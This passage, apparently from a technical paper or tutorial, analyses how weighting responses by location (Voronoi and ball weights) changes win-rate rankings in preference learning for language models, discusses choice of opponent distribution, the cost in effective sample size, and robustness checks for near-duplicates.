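Weighting makes the ranking depend less on the number of copies and more on where the responses lie. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a line from 0 to 1, the boundaries between their cells are at 0.2 and 0.5, so their Voronoi weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weighted average win rates are then 51.7% for $a$, 54.2% for $b$ and 46.8% for $c$. Response $b$ ranks first even though none of the responses is a copy, because $b$ overtakes $a$ when $c$ has more than 42% of the weight, and here $c$ has 50%.

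If the line ended at 0.8 instead of 1, $c$ would hold 37.5% of the weight and $a$ would rank first. The winner changes when the endpoint passes about 0.87, and the annotators' choices provide no basis for placing it above or below that value.

With more than one dimension, the choice of units can also change the ranking. In the earlier example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ at three corners of the unit square, $a$ ranks first. Doubling the vertical scale raises the weight of $c$ from 0.375 to 0.469, which puts $b$ first. Developers make this kind of change when they rescale an embedding's coordinates to have equal variance, a common step before computing distances, or when they weight the coordinates using Cao's method.

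Isolated responses also gain influence. Suppose 99 ordinary answers are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.2 on the line, and one odd answer, perhaps in the wrong language, is at 1. The odd answer gets 40% of the weight, the ordinary answer nearest to it gets another 40%, and the other 98 share the remaining 20%. The ranking then depends mostly on how each answer does against those two. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's ball weights would give the odd answer 33% at a radius of 0.1 and 8% at a radius of 0.01.

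Equal weights are no less arbitrary, since each answer's influence then depends on how many versions of it the dataset happens to contain. A developer can at least fix the embedding and the space before collecting any responses, and publish both. Adding near-duplicates later will then have little effect, though adding isolated responses may have a large one. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user, but argue that their framework helps to reveal the assumptions about the space behind a given set of weights. Removing nonsensical answers and drawing the space narrowly around plausible ones would limit the damage.

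### When the number of copies is information

An average win rate is always measured against some set of opponents. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as its chance of beating an opponent drawn from the distribution that generated the comparison candidates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, treat that distribution as the developer's choice. They prove that only a form of win rate can score language models in a way that respects both annotators' preferences and how often each answer occurs. Under these conditions, if 30% of the opponents come from one source and 70% from another, the score must be the average of the scores against each source, weighted 30% and 70%.

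Zhang and Ranganath also prove that if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the same language model is best against every distribution of opponents. The choice of distribution can therefore change the winner only when preferences do not follow a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, as in the three-type example. The table compares three choices for that example, assuming that a chatbot currently gives answer $a$ 80% of the time and that the responses lie on the line as before.

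| Opponents | Shares of $a$, $b$, $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's current answers | 80%, 10%, 10% | 50.9% | 40.2% | 52.6% | $c$ |
| Uniform spread over the line | 20%, 30%, 50% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 46.8% | $b$ |
| Each idea equally | 33% each | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% | $a$ |

The first row measures how often users would prefer a response to what they get now. If the chatbot often repeats an answer, the repeats should count, because users see them. With a random sample of the chatbot's answers, the standard fit ranks responses by this win rate without any weights, so discounting the repeats would be an error. Sampling from the chatbot also avoids the mismatch between comparison data and model output that Oko, Ulichney and colleagues linked to severe welfare losses in RLHF.

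But preference datasets are seldom random samples of one chatbot's answers, because developers combine answers from several models and filter them. Halpern and colleagues argue that the number of variants of an answer therefore reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. The answer that beats the chatbot's also changes when the chatbot does. If the chatbot switched entirely to $c$, then $b$ would win 64% of the time. If it then switched to $b$, $a$ would win 64% of the time, and if it switched back to $a$, $c$ would win 55% of the time.

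A uniform spread over possible responses suits a reward model meant for several language models, because it does not depend on what any one model tends to write. Procaccia and colleagues interpret their weighted fit as an approximation to this target. But "uniform" is undefined until someone chooses the units and limits of the response space, and much of that space may contain nothing that anyone would write.

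Giving each distinct idea equal weight makes sense when answers represent separate positions or proposals and the number of paraphrases of each is accidental. The developer then has to decide what counts as one idea. If $c$ stands for descriptions of food in Paris and the developer treats restaurants and markets as separate ideas, food gets half the weight and $b$ wins. A rare idea, even if it is bad, also counts as much as a common one.

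Even when the rewards leave out frequency, it still affects the chatbot because, as in Nash learning, training usually penalizes departures from the original model. Halpern and colleagues show that ideal training gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times a factor that rises with its reward. An answer that the original model writes often therefore keeps that advantage, whichever weights the developer used to fit the rewards.

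### The cost in data

Unequal weights make the fit rely on fewer responses. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of responses,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_x w(x)^2} .$$

With equal weights, this is the actual number of responses, $m$. If a few responses hold nearly all the weight, it is close to the number of those few.

For the three corners of the unit square, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.91. Adding the near-duplicate at (0.9,1) changes the weights to 0.340, 0.240, 0.025 and 0.395, whose squares sum to 0.330, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ rises only to 3.03. Splitting the pair's weight equally would raise it to 3.83. Much of the loss therefore comes from the uneven split within the pair, which a developer can correct without changing the pair's total.

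The loss can be much greater when a few responses are isolated. In the example with 99 ordinary answers and one odd one, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.1. If the errors in a response's estimated win rates are independent and equally large, the standard error of its average win rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. With 100 comparisons per pair, each win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The average over 100 opponents has a standard error of about 0.5 points with equal weights and 2.8 points with Voronoi weights.

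Weighting reduces the effective sample size even more in chatbot training, because the fit multiplies each comparison by two weights, one for each response. If each response appears in one comparison and the developer pairs responses at random, the effective number of comparisons is about $(n_{\text{eff}}/m)^2$ times the actual number, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of responses and $m$ is the actual number. When $n_{\text{eff}}$ is half of $m$, 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 250.

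This loss may still be worth accepting, because random error shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons but the distortion from copies does not. With little data, a developer might compromise by averaging each Voronoi weight with $1/m$, which raises $n_{\text{eff}}$ but restores some of the copies' influence.

### Checks before relying on the weights

A developer can first check whether the top response does at least as well as each rival against every opponent. If so, copies cannot displace it. Otherwise, the developer can duplicate each response's existing results in turn, as Fleisig and colleagues did with the Chatbot Arena votes, and refit the ranking each time.

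Adding new near-duplicates with their own comparisons is a more realistic test. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reran a ranking experiment with eight agents after adding eight clones, each just above or below its original in the true ranking. Ranking errors generally rose, though some increase is expected with twice as many agents. The developer should also remove near-duplicates already in the data and refit, then do the same with an equal number of random comparisons to see how much of any change is due to chance.

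To check the embedding, the developer can look at the closest pairs and see how often annotators chose each response. If one response in such a pair wins 90% of the time over many comparisons, the embedding has missed something important. The pair also gives a lower bound on $K$. For example, a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and a 90% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so $K$ is at least 2.2/0.14, or about 16.

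Finally, the developer can repeat the weighted fit with other embeddings, scales and spaces, and report the top response, $n_{\text{eff}}$ and the total weight of each group of similar responses for each fit. For $a$, $b$ and $c$ on the line, the developer would report that $a$ wins if the space ends before 0.87 and $b$ wins if it ends later. Anyone using the ranking could then see that the winner depends on the choice of space.
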